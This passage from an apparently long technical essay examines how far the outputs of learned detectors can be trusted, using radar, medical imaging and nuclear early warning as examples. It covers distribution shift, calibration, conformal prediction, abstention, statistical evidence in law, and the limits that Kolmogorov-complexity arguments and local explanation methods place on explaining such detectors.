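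Accuracy also depends on the angle from which the radar looks down. With the amount of training data held fixed, accuracy averaged 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Shaya also tried a library that had images of all but a few vehicles at the test angle. At a 45-degree gap, the network recognised those few only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when the library had no images of any vehicle at the test angle, and it mostly mistook them for vehicles that the library did have at that angle. A military library is likely to have this kind of gap for rare foreign equipment, which is what analysts most want to find.

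### Calibration, and what happens to it elsewhere

A detector is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies. For a yes-or-no detector with score *s*(*X*) and true label *Y*, where 1 means the thing is present, this is

P(*Y* = 1 | *s*(*X*) = *p*) = *p* for every *p*

In practice testers use the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each bin, and average the gaps:

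ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of predictions in bin *b* and *N* is the total. If a bin holds 200 predictions with an average confidence of 90% and 160 of them (80%) are right, its gap is 10 percentage points. The result depends partly on how testers draw the bins, and it is unreliable on small test sets (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*).

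Calibration alone does not make a detector useful. If 100 of a million objects are launchers, a program that gave every object a score of 0.0001 would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help users find the launchers. Users also need scores that tend to be higher for launchers than for other objects.

Shift can damage these two properties separately. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, one network still ranked patients with pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) above patients without it fairly well at Stanford. But the threshold that had caught 42.4% of oedema cases at the original hospital caught only 0.8% at Stanford, about one of the 121 cases, because the scores had moved relative to the threshold.

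Shaya reports accuracy but no calibration figures. However, the expected calibration error is always at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy. If the network's confidence on the unfamiliar terrains had averaged only 60%, the error would have been at least 37 points. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which compares calibration methods on MSTAR, also describes shift as a serious problem for calibration in radar images, especially when training sets are small.

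Engineers usually correct poor calibration with temperature scaling. They divide the network's raw output *z* by a constant *T* before turning it into a score, so the score becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*)), and choose the *T* that fits best on held-out images. A *T* above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and a *T* below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. With *z* = 2, the score is 0.88 at *T* = 1 and 0.94 at *T* = 0.75.

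Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, tested whether the scaling still works on images from another hospital system. They trained two networks on Stanford X-rays to detect collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs, fitted *T* on Stanford images, and then applied the networks and *T* to the other system's images. The chance that a sick patient's image scored higher than a healthy patient's fell by 7 to 13 points. The scaling hardly changed the calibration error, while average confidence on wrong answers rose in all four combinations of network and condition, in one case from 72% to 76%.

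The agreement among the four is less impressive than it looks, because all four fitted temperatures were below 1. Any such *T* moves every prediction away from 0.5 without changing the verdicts, so confidence on wrong answers has to rise. The temperatures may have been this low because Zhang and colleagues used the same 202 Stanford images to select the networks, test them and fit *T*, which probably made the networks look better at Stanford than they were.

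In the same study, one network had a calibration error of only 2.2 points for collapsed lungs at the new site before any scaling, but its average confidence on its wrong answers was 83%. Collapsed lungs are rare, so the many easy healthy images presumably dominate the calibration error and can keep it low even when the network is very confident in its mistakes.

Some methods improve calibration when a detector's inputs differ from its training data. Roschewitz and colleagues compared methods on 420 models and eight tasks, including chest X-rays and mammograms. For single models, the best results came from adding unrelated images (photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images) when fitting the correction to the model's confidence. Averaging several models and starting from large pretrained ones also helped. But better calibration on shifted data often came with worse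 calibration on familiar data, and an engineer has to choose which to favor before knowing which kind of data the detector will receive.

### Sets of labels and declining to answer

Conformal prediction replaces the score with a set of labels and attaches a guarantee. *Multi-Scale Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets out the standard construction. Engineers first define how strange a label looks for an image, for instance as 1 minus the score the detector gives that label. They compute the strangeness *A*ᵢ of the true label for each of *n* known cases, usually ones they kept out of training. For a new image they then try each possible label *y*, compute its strangeness *A*(*y*), and count:

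p(*y*) = (1 + number of known cases with *A*ᵢ ≥ *A*(*y*)) / (*n* + 1)

The prediction set contains every label *y* with p(*y*) above a chosen error rate α. Suppose there are 99 known cases, α is 0.1, and a new image has a launcher score of 0.64. The label "launcher" then has a strangeness of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. If 30 known cases were at least that strange, p = (30 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.31, which is above α, so the set includes "launcher". The label "no launcher" has a strangeness of 0.64. If only 4 known cases were at least that strange, p = (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05, which is below α, and the output is the set {launcher}.

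The set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the detector is. The proof requires only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the known cases and the new one is equally likely. The true label's strangeness is then equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1 values, and the method drops the label only when it ranks among the strangest fraction α.

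This guarantee is an average over all cases, so it ensures very little for rare targets. With one launcher per 10,000 objects, a program that always returned {no launcher} would be right 99.99% of the time but miss every launcher. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found a milder version of this problem in photographs of skin. The overall guarantee held, but the sets included the correct label too rarely for melanoma and more often than required for harmless moles. A separate guarantee for each class would require a collection of known cases for each, which may be hard to get for launchers.

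A yes-or-no detector also has few possible label sets: one label, the other, or both. Mehrtens and colleagues note that such a detector can meet a 90% guarantee while returning both labels for 90% of images and a single wrong label for the rest.

The guarantee no longer holds when new data stop resembling the old data. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that models predicting chronic kidney disease produced sets containing the true answer in 22% to 25% of cases on hospital records from a different source, against a target of 90%. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study with COVID-19 data, found coverage between 83.6% and 99.9% in validation and between 12% and 100% afterwards. Mehrtens and colleagues found that the guarantee failed on tissue slides from new clinics, and also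 when they changed only the proportion of tumours. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored it.

A collapse in coverage is a useful signal that a model is being used outside its proper domain. The kidney study presents this signal as immediate, but measuring coverage requires the true answers. A hospital gets those within weeks or months, while an analyst looking for launchers in a foreign forest may never get them.

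A detector can also abstain, passing a case to a person when its confidence falls below a level λ. Mehrtens and colleagues describe a procedure that uses known cases to choose λ so that, with high probability, at least a share 1 − α of the answers the detector gives are correct. This also assumes that new cases resemble old ones. Chapagai and colleagues measured the effect of abstention after detectors were moved to Hanoi. Keeping only the half of one network's flags furthest above the threshold reduced the share of false ones from 56.6% to 42.1%, still far more than most people would expect among cases a system is sure about.

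Ideally a detector would also abstain on kinds of object that were absent from its training data. Awais and colleagues left one ship type at a time out of training and tested whether measures of uncertainty could identify it. A common method, which switches off parts of the network at random and measures how much the output varies, did about as well as chance. Measuring distance from the training examples worked well for tankers in one collection, where an unfamiliar tanker received a higher uncertainty score than a familiar ship 88% of the time. In the other collection, the figure for tankers was 48%. Both figures are for the best of six models, so someone who had to pick a model in advance would probably do worse.

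### Warning systems that learn from simulated attacks

Historical data for training nuclear early warning systems are limited. The only nuclear attacks in war, in 1945, were carried out by bomber aircraft, so they left no record like that of a missile attack. Rautenbach (2022), in *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command*, concludes that much of the training data for such systems will have to be simulated. He acknowledges that extensive records exist for launches of older ballistic missiles, but says data on newer types must also be simulated.

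A detector can learn to recognise a rocket launch from plenty of real examples, such as missile tests and space launches, but it has no real examples of an attack. Test launches tend to come one at a time, often with notice, whereas an attack might involve hundreds of missiles, decoys and damaged sensors. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, sees the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle, and notes that crises also depend on the history and strategic culture of the states involved. An adversary can also widen this gap on purpose. The opening observations of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) document *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* include a warning that opposing forces will behave in deceptive ways that quickly make training data obsolete.

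Engineers can simulate as many attacks as they like, which solves the shortage of examples only in number, because every simulated attack follows the programmers' assumptions. If the programmers had not thought of sunlight on high clouds, their simulator would have produced no images like those that caused the Soviet alarm of 1983.

Testers cannot calibrate an attack warning against reality either. To verify that warnings with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten, they would need a fair number of such warnings, some of them true. They can establish that the system is right about 90% of the simulated attacks it scores at 90%, but applying that result to real attacks requires a judgement about how good the simulator is. Quiet years provide many real examples of no attack, so testers can get a decent estimate of the false alarm rate in peacetime. The base rate of attack remains a guess,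 and it presumably rises in a crisis, when the false alarm rate may change as well.

### Whether a frequency is evidence about one case

All these numbers describe groups, but an analyst must judge a single alarm, and a lender a single applicant. This raises the question of whether a frequency gives them a reason to believe anything about the individual case.

L. Jonathan Cohen posed a puzzle about this in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) that is well known among philosophers of law. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 have paid and the others climbed the fence. Nobody issued tickets. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission, with no evidence except these numbers. The probability that he didn't pay is 0.501, and civil courts normally require only that a claim be more likely true than false. Yet most people think he should not lose. If he did, the organisers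 could win against all thousand spectators, including the 499 who paid.

The case still seems wrong with 990 gatecrashers, so the low figure is not the problem. Yet courts readily accept an eyewitness who is right much less often than 99% of the time.

Judith Jarvis Thomson replied in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that evidence against an individual must have an appropriate causal connection to the fact in dispute. If the spectator climbed the fence, that caused the eyewitness to say so, but it doesn't explain the headcount, which would have been practically the same if he had paid.

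In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher describe the difference in terms of sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. A court relying on the headcount would have believed the spectator was a gatecrasher even if he had paid, whereas a court relying on the eyewitness probably would not have. The three think courts should care about sensitivity for a practical reason, not for its own sake. If courts decided by headcounts, paying would hardly protect anyone from being sued, so people would have less reason to pay.

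The base rate of launchers in a region is clearly bare statistical evidence of this kind. A detector's alarm seems different, because the detector responds to an image that this particular object helped to cause. On Thomson's account, the alarm resembles the eyewitness's testimony, provided that the part of the image that triggered it came from the launcher.

Learned detectors can fail to meet this proviso. If the score depended on the ground around the vehicle, as in Shaya's experiments, the alarm might also have sounded for a fuel truck on the same spot. If a pneumonia score depended on the marks of a portable X-ray machine, a healthy patient on that machine might have received the same score. Like the headcount, such outputs indicate only that most cases from this place or machine are positive. One detector can produce both alarms that meet the proviso and alarms that don't, and a score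 of 0.95 doesn't distinguish them. Credit scores mix the two kinds of evidence more openly, since they count an applicant's own missed payments alongside patterns from other people's loans.

Sensitivity can't replace frequencies, however. In the launcher example, most of the 95 true alarms may well be sensitive, because the detector probably would not have sounded without the launcher. The 9,999 false alarms sounded when no launcher was there. An analyst looking at a single alarm cannot tell whether it is true or false, so the best available guide is still how often such alarms are correct.

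The frequency of correct alarms also depends on which alarms count as "such alarms". For example, 1% of all alarms might be correct, but 30% of those near a known missile base. Both frequencies can be accurate, and the analyst should normally use the one for the narrower group, as long as that group contains enough past cases to give a reliable figure. If the group is narrowed until it contains only the present case, there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

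So a frequency can justify a degree of belief about one case, and it can justify cheap or reversible steps such as another satellite pass or a blood test. The rodeo example is a reason to hesitate mainly when the decision-maker holds something against a person, as a court does and a lender arguably does. A doctor who orders a test because 30% of similar patients have pneumonia does not wrong the patient.

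### Explanations and the three doubts

Rule-based detectors raise the same doubts. A CFAR detector marks a bright shed as a target, the people who write a rule may have seen few relevant cases, and in the Tornado case a rule was applied to an aircraft that its writers had not allowed for. But people can inspect a rule's criteria, work out beforehand that any friendly aircraft with a steep descent and a dead transponder will count as a missile, and decide whether they accept that.

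A good explanation of a learned detector would bring some of this benefit. If it showed that the detector relies on the background, engineers could predict failure on new terrain and collect different images. But the explanation alone would not sharpen the blurred image, add examples to the collection, or make the new terrain more like the old. For example, one model in the kidney study was a logistic regression, which uses the same weighted-sum formula as the two-feature launcher detector and is about as readable as learned models get. On the new hospital's records, it gave a single confident answer for every patient, and roughly three quarters of those answers were wrong.

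Explanations could still be useful if they showed which outputs to distrust. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a network was more often correct when its heat map was concentrated on the relevant part of the chest. They added this measure to an error detector based on the network's confidence and fitted the combination at the original hospital. The addition did not raise the chance of ranking a correct output above a wrong one by more than about one percentage point in any setting. For one network, outputs with concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the original hospital but more often right in Hanoi, so adding the measure made error detection worse in Hanoi.

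Zhang and colleagues had somewhat more success using heat maps to look for the cause of an error. In 15 of 18 confident and correct detections of a collapsed lung, one network's map centred on the upper right lung, which suggests that the network had learned where the condition tends to appear in the Stanford images. This is a plausible lead for an engineer, though it rests on a few dozen images that the researchers judged by eye. The maps would not have helped a doctor with a single patient, because those for all eight confident false alarms looked the same as those for the correct detections.

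## The argument from length: a complete explanation may be too long to grasp

A full explanation of those X-ray networks would have done far more than the heat maps, because a doctor could have used it to work out the output for any image. The argument from length is that a good detector for a hard task cannot have such an explanation:

1. People can grasp only short accounts.
2. The task is complex, in that no short rule gives the right answer for every input.
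3. A detector that does well at the task must reproduce most of that complexity.
4. So an account that is true of the detector on every input is long, and nobody can grasp it.

The evidence for the first premise concerns how much people can read and remember. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, estimate that a person who read English day and night would take in about 4 billion bits a year, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. The record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits. They were considering large language models, and even a small one, with 7 billion parameters at 8 bits each, would take 14 years to read. ResNet-50 has 25 million parameters, or about 800 million bits at 32 bits each. Someone could read those in ten weeks at the same rate, but would remember almost none of them.

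Some long accounts are easy to follow because they are repetitive. Suzuki and Wang reply that a repetitive account always has a shorter equivalent, just as one line of code can print "01" a million times. So the argument has to be about the shortest possible account of a detector.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function or string is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million repetitions of "01" have a very low complexity. A record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about two million bits, because no program much shorter than the record would reproduce it. The choice of programming language changes the length by at most a constant, since adding a translator lets a program in one language run in another. That constant can matter, though, because in a language with a built-in command for ResNet-50, the network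 would have a complexity of a few bits.

No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. A working program shows that the complexity is at most that program's length, but there may always be a shorter one that nobody has thought of.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) applies this measure to explanations. It treats an explanation as a second function *g* that approximates the system's function *f*, and counts it as interpretable if its complexity K(*g*) is at most some limit *k*. The central theorem is that an explanation significantly simpler than the system must differ from it on at least one input. If *g* matched *f* everywhere, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *f* could not be more complex than *g*. A perfect explanation is therefore exactly as complex as the system. This also means that a system with a short program, such as the CFAR brightness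 rule, has a perfect explanation that is short.

All this follows almost directly from the definition, and it leaves open whether any particular detector is complex.

### Twenty cues and one page

A counting argument gives one reason to expect complexity. There is one program of 0 bits, two of 1 bit, four of 2 bits, and so on, for a total of 2^(*k*+1) − 1 programs of *k* bits or fewer. Each computes at most one function, so at most that many functions have a description of *k* bits or fewer.

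Suppose a launcher detector receives only 20 yes-or-no cues, such as "longer than 10 metres" or "near a road". The cues have 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations. A detector labels each combination "launcher" or "no launcher", so there are 2^1,048,576 possible detectors. A page of 3,000 characters at 8 bits each holds 24,000 bits, so descriptions of up to one page can specify fewer than 2^24,001 detectors. The share of possible detectors with a one-page description is therefore below 2^(−1,024,575), which is effectively zero.

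A table listing the label for every combination of 20 yes-or-no cues would take 1,048,576 bits, or about 44 pages. Each further cue doubles the length, so with 30 cues the table would fill about 45,000 pages. An image of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has 2^10,000 possible versions, or about 10^3,010. Nobody could write a table of labels for all of them, because the observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms.

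The 44-page table also shows a weakness in the premise that people can grasp only short accounts. Anyone could look up a combination in a minute or so, so the table would pass the test that a trained person can work out any output in reasonable time. But it would not show readers which cues matter most or where the detector is likely to go wrong, and as an account gets longer, people lose that overview long before they lose the ability to look up an answer.

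### Random tasks and real ones

Most of the detectors in this count are random tables, in which two nearly identical vehicles are as likely to get opposite labels as the same one. Rao argues that any explanation shorter than such a table is, with high probability, wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. The theorem as stated covers explanations almost as long as the table, which cannot be right, because a list of the correct labels for 60% of the combinations, with "no launcher" for the rest, would be wrong on only about 20% of them. Rao's proof works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. With 20 cues that is 189,000 bits, or eight pages, so the result still holds for a one-page explanation.

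Real tasks are not random labellings. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) accepts that almost all sequences are incompressible, but argues that the learning problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. A detector's success is evidence of structure, because if the labels were random, the training labels would carry no information about the others, and no detector could do better than guessing on held-out images. Shaya's radar network did well on held-out images from familiar terrain, so it must have found some regularity, even if part of it lay in the background.

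Researchers can measure how much structure a network finds with prequential coding. A sender and a receiver have the same images and the same training program, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first few labels in full. Both sides train a network on them and use its predictions to encode the next batch. A label that the network assigned probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is about 0.01 bits at a probability of 99% and nearly 7 bits at 1%. Both sides then retrain on all the labels sent so far and continue with the next batch.

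*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) applied this to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With the best network, which had a test accuracy of 99.5%, all 60,000 training labels could be encoded in 4,100 bits, about 98% fewer than the roughly 199,000 needed without a model. Digits are easier to recognize than launchers or pneumonia, and the labels for harder tasks would presumably compress less.

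The 4,100 bits would fit on a sixth of a page, but they do not explain the network. They leave out the images and the training program, which *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats as prior knowledge. A receiver who has the bits, the images and the program can rebuild the trained network, even though the sender never transmits a parameter, as *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) therefore uses this code length to estimate the Kolmogorov complexity of the data and the model together.

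So "run this training program on these images and labels" is a true and complete account of the network, and a short one if the reader already has the images. But readers would have to run the training to learn anything from it. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, which Suzuki and Wang list among the limitations of their work. Even a detector with a very short program might have no explanation that a person could use.

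### How much a shorter account must get wrong

Rao's central theorem guarantees only that a simpler explanation will be wrong on at least one input, and that error may be harmless. If a one-page rule differed from the launcher detector only on a combination of cues that never occurs, analysts would lose nothing. But the exception could also be the case that matters most, like the alignment of sun, clouds and satellite that may have caused the Soviet alarm of 1983.

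Rao does not estimate the number of errors from the gap in complexity, but there is a simple way to do it. Take a rule of *k* bits and add a list of every input on which the detector departs from it. Together they describe the detector completely, so they cannot be shorter than its shortest description. If each exception takes *n* bits to name, the number of exceptions *e* must satisfy, up to small terms,

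*e* ≥ (K(*f*) − *k*) / *n*

If a detector with 20 cues had a complexity of 500,000 bits, a one-page rule would be wrong on at least (500,000 − 24,000) / 20 = 23,800 of the possible cue combinations, or 2.3%.

The formula guarantees much less for image networks. ResNet-50 has a complexity of at most about 800 million bits, not counting the short program that runs it, and an input image of the usual size takes about 1.2 million bits. So the formula can't guarantee more than about 700 exceptions among all possible images. A real network probably departs from any one-page rule far more often than that, but its number of parameters doesn't prove it.

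This affects Rao's conclusion that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error all at once. The conclusion requires the error to become serious as the gap in complexity grows. But the theorem Rao cites for this concerns worst-case error, which for a yes-or-no detector is the same whether the explanation is wrong about one input or a million. Rao has a stronger case against rules that demand "full explainability" without specifying how much error they allow. No system whose complexity exceeds what people can grasp can satisfy such a rule, although someone would still have to show that a given detector is that complex.

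### Smooth functions of many inputs

Many detectors respond fairly smoothly, so that a small change in the image changes the score only a little. Rao concludes that the length of an explanation for such functions grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Scale each of the *d* inputs to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the score changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. Cut each input's range into *m* intervals, which divides the space into *m*^*d* cells, and write down one score per cell. Smaller cells give a smaller error *δ*. For a given number of inputs, the description takes on the order of

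(*L*/*δ*)^*d* × log(*L*/*δ*) bits

With ten intervals per input, a function of 2 inputs needs 100 cells, a function of 6 needs a million, and a function of 20 needs 10^20.

However, this shows only that a description of that length is enough, and a shorter one may also be enough. For example, the average brightness of 10,000 pixels is a smooth function of 10,000 inputs, but "take the average" explains it completely.

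Rao also offers a lower bound as confirmation that the exponential growth is unavoidable, but solving it for the length gives roughly *d* × log₂(*L*/*δ*) bits, which grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. The bound also can't hold for every smooth function, because a constant score is smooth and has a very short description.

A counting argument shows that some smooth functions need exponentially long descriptions. If each of the *m*^*d* cells contains a small bump that points either up or down, there are 2^(*m*^*d*) different functions. If the bumps are taller than *δ*, no single explanation with an error of at most *δ* can fit two of these functions, so most of them need a description of about *m*^*d* bits. But nobody has shown that launcher or pneumonia detectors need descriptions this long.

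Real images also occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, since neighbouring pixels tend to vary together. Rao shows that if the data have a lower dimension than the space around them, the lower dimension sets the exponent (10 instead of 1,000 in Rao's example). This makes a manageable explanation more likely, but the result concerns average error over the data, not error on every input. An explanation could have a low average error and still be wrong about a decoy that an adversary built to be unlike anything in the collection.

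### A trade-off between performance and length

The premise that a good detector must reproduce most of the task's complexity is doubtful, because a detector that errs on 1% of inputs may be much simpler than the task. Suzuki and Wang replace this premise with a proof that four conditions cannot all hold: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that people can interpret, and complete faithfulness. They use shortness in place of interpretability, reasoning that people cannot interpret an explanation that is too long. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use its text to compute the system's output probabilities to any desired precision.

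Let *Q*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the system gives to output *y* for input *x*, and let *ℓ* be the length of the explanation in bits. The conditional Kolmogorov complexity *C*(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. On average over the inputs and true outputs in the environment,

−log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) + *ℓ* + 2 log₂(*ℓ* + 1) ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*) + *c*

The first term is the log-perplexity, which is low when the system gives the true output a high probability. The constant *c* is the same for every system and every input.

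The inequality holds because the explanation and a correction together form a program for the true output. The explanation gives the system's probabilities, which let a standard coding method specify the true output in about −log₂ *Q*(*y*|*x*) more bits. The term 2 log₂(*ℓ* + 1) covers the bits that mark where the explanation ends. Suppose the shortest program for a page of text that a language model should produce has 5,000 bits, and the model's log-perplexity is 1,000. Then, ignoring the constant, the explanation needs nearly 4,000 bits.

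But the constant, which is negative, may be too large to ignore. Suzuki and Wang give no value for it, but it includes three times the length of the program that reads the explanations. If the explanations are in ordinary English, that program has to interpret English, so it could well be longer than any explanation it reads.

Suzuki and Wang also concede that they have little hope of computing the complexity of a realistic environment. They hypothesize that it is high for text, because text generation performed poorly until large language models arrived. Random outputs alone would not be enough, because randomness raises the log-perplexity of even the best system and so adds to both sides of the inequality.

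### One label, or a million

Suzuki and Wang do not apply their theorem to yes-or-no detectors, so what follows is an inference from it. A launcher detector has two possible outputs. A program that always prints "launcher", or always prints "no launcher", needs only a small fixed number of bits. *C*(*y*|*x*) is therefore never more than a small constant, and the inequality sets almost no minimum length for the explanation. Under their definition, an explanation for a single image only has to give the output probabilities. "0.95" does so completely, but it doesn't explain why the score is 0.95. Suzuki and Wang note that an explanation of the whole system must be at least about as long as the one for any single input, but here that minimum is only a few characters.

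One could try to restore the bound by treating a large batch of images as one input and the list of their labels as one output. A list of a million labels can have a complexity of about a million bits, and a full explanation of the detector would have to account for every label.

When targets are rare, however, the list is simple. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000,000 objects were launchers. Twenty bits are enough to identify any one of the million, so a program can list all the launchers in 2,000 bits without using the images. Even for a perfect detector, the minimum explanation length set by the bound is then at most about a twelfth of a page. At the same base rate, the batch would need more than ten million objects before the bound could require a whole page.

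Lists with more evenly balanced labels can be more complex, but how much a network can learn about them also limits their complexity. For the MNIST labels, *C*(*y*|*x*) is at most 4,100 bits plus the length of the training program, which might be a few pages if written compactly. On the evidence of this batch, the inequality cannot require a longer explanation than that.

A larger batch helps only if the rule behind the labels is complex. If a short rule gives the right labels, *C*(*y*|*x*) stays small however many images the batch contains. Without a short rule, a large enough batch can raise the bound until any explanation of an accurate detector must be long. So batches make the theorem relevant to detectors, but someone would first have to show that the task is complex, which is one of the premises of the argument from length.

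### What remains unproved for a given detector

Nobody has proved, for any particular detector, that its shortest accurate explanation is long. A general proof may be impossible. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that every consistent system of axioms has a limit, and that the system cannot prove of any particular object that its Kolmogorov complexity exceeds that limit. A counting argument shows that nearly all functions are complex, but not which ones. Researchers can prove more about a fixed format, for instance that no decision tree with fifty questions matches a certain detector, but a short explanation in some other format might still match it.

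Indirect evidence favours the argument. Radiologists and engineers have had strong reasons, and decades, to look for a page of rules that detects pneumonia as well as a good network does, and they have apparently not found one. This is weaker evidence about any particular network, because they were looking for rules that detect pneumonia, not rules that reproduce that network's outputs, including its mistakes.

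Those mistakes are a further reason to expect a long explanation, because a trained network can be more complex than its task. The CFAR rule marks bright spots in one line. A network trained to do the same might have millions of fitted numbers and would presumably depart from the rule on some unusual images. A full explanation of the network would have to cover every such departure, so it is unlikely for an existing network even when the task is easy. This does not rule out a simpler detector that does the same job.

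## The argument from single cases: what explaining one output leaves open

An analyst who receives one alarm may only need to know why that image got a high score. The answer could be short even if the detector has no short description. Most explanation software relies on this possibility and produces local explanations, each of which covers a single output.

A local explanation has to contain more than the score. An analyst who learns that the object's length mattered learns that a different length would have led to a different score, which is a fact about other images. So the value of a local explanation depends on how much an analyst can learn from it about other inputs.

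### Four ways to explain one alarm

The gradient lists how fast the score changes with each feature. If the slope for length is 0.03 per metre, an object one metre longer should score about 0.03 higher, as long as the slope stays roughly the same over that metre. The size of the gradient is the slope in the steepest direction. For an image, the features are the pixels, and many heat maps show the gradient in colour.

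SHAP divides the score among the features, using a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out the winnings of a group of players. Let *v*(*S*) be the average score when the features in the set *S* keep their values from the input in question and all the others take values from a background collection, such as the training data. With *d* features, feature *j* receives

Φ_j = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

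where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *j*. This amounts to adding the features one at a time, noting how much the average score changes when *j* joins, and averaging that change over every possible order.

Suppose a detector gives 0.9 to objects that are both bright and long, and 0.1 to everything else. In the background collection half the objects are bright and a fifth are long, independently of each other. The average score is then 0.18. It rises to 0.26 if we fix "bright", to 0.50 if we fix "long", and to 0.90 if we fix both. For an object that is bright and long,

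Φ(bright) = ½ (0.26 − 0.18) + ½ (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.24

Φ(long) = ½ (0.50 − 0.18) + ½ (0.90 − 0.26) = 0.48

The two values add up to 0.72, which is the score minus the average. Length gets twice as much credit as brightness, even though the detector requires both and the score would drop to 0.1 if either were missing. The difference arises only because long objects are rarer than bright ones in the background collection. If a fifth of the objects were bright and half were long, the two values would swap, with no change to the detector.

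An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, such as "contrast at least 2.5 and length between 10 and 14 metres", and inputs that satisfy it usually get the same verdict. Its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule, and its precision is the share of those that get the same verdict. A perfect anchor has a precision of 100%.

A counterfactual is a similar input with the opposite verdict. A bank might tell an applicant that its model would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £200 more a month. A strong counterfactual is the closest input with the opposite verdict, so every input closer than that keeps the original one. A weak counterfactual is any input with the opposite verdict, and closer ones may exist. Software in practice searches near the input and returns weak ones, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations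 Informative?*

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular explanation methods, despite their different descriptions, all approximate the model around a given input with a simpler function. They differ only in which neighbourhood of that input they use and how they measure the approximation's error. The eight include gradients, a version of SHAP, and LIME, which fits a linear formula to the model's scores on random variations of the input.

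### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask how much a user can learn about the rest of the model from such an approximation. They start with the class of all functions the detector might be, given what the user already knows. Learning the score for one input *x*₀ rules out the functions that give *x*₀ a different score, and learning the explanation then rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining functions are, as a set, less flexible than before.

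They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Draw *n* inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ at random and toss a coin for each, so that σᵢ is +1 or −1. Then find the function in the class that agrees best with the coins:

R_n(F) = E [ max over *f* in F of (1/*n*) Σ σᵢ *f*(*x*ᵢ) ]

Scores here run from −1 to 1, with an alarm above 0. A class that can fit any coin tosses has a complexity of 1. A class with a single function has a complexity of 0, because there is no other function to choose when the coins change, and its agreements and disagreements with them average out. A class of two functions, one that always gives 1 and one that always gives −1, has a complexity of 0.5 when *n* is 2. Half the time the two coins match and one of the functions fits them perfectly, for a value of 1. The other half of the time, the best value is 0.

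The test is lenient because any reduction in complexity counts, however small. Some explanations still fail it for every class. A heat map that highlights the brightest object regardless of the detector rules out nothing. An explanation that only repeats the score also rules out nothing, although it is perfectly faithful.

Gradients pass the test for linear functions, where the score and the gradient at one point determine the whole function. They fail for the class of all differentiable functions, because we can take the function that best fits some random labels and bend it in a tiny region around *x*₀ until its gradient there matches the explanation. The random inputs almost certainly lie outside that region, so the function fits them as well as before. Gradients also fail for functions that look linear from a distance but have tiny, steep wiggles, since the gradient at one point reflects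 only the wiggle.

SHAP does no better, even though it uses scores from far away. The SHAP values for *x*₀ depend only on the overall average and on inputs that share at least one feature value with *x*₀. A decision tree of unlimited depth can produce the required SHAP values and still fit random labels, using branches so narrow that they contain no such inputs.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
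|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with limited slope and curvature |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Imperfect anchor | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Perfect anchor | | Decision trees of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | Decision trees of any depth, all differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with limited slope, if the user also learns the counterfactual's score |
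| Strong counterfactual | | Decision trees of any depth, all differentiable functions |

Perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals are informative for such large classes of functions because they guarantee the output throughout a region. A gradient is also informative for all differentiable functions with limited slope if it comes with a radius around *x*₀ and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. The usual software does not establish that limit, so someone has to do so.

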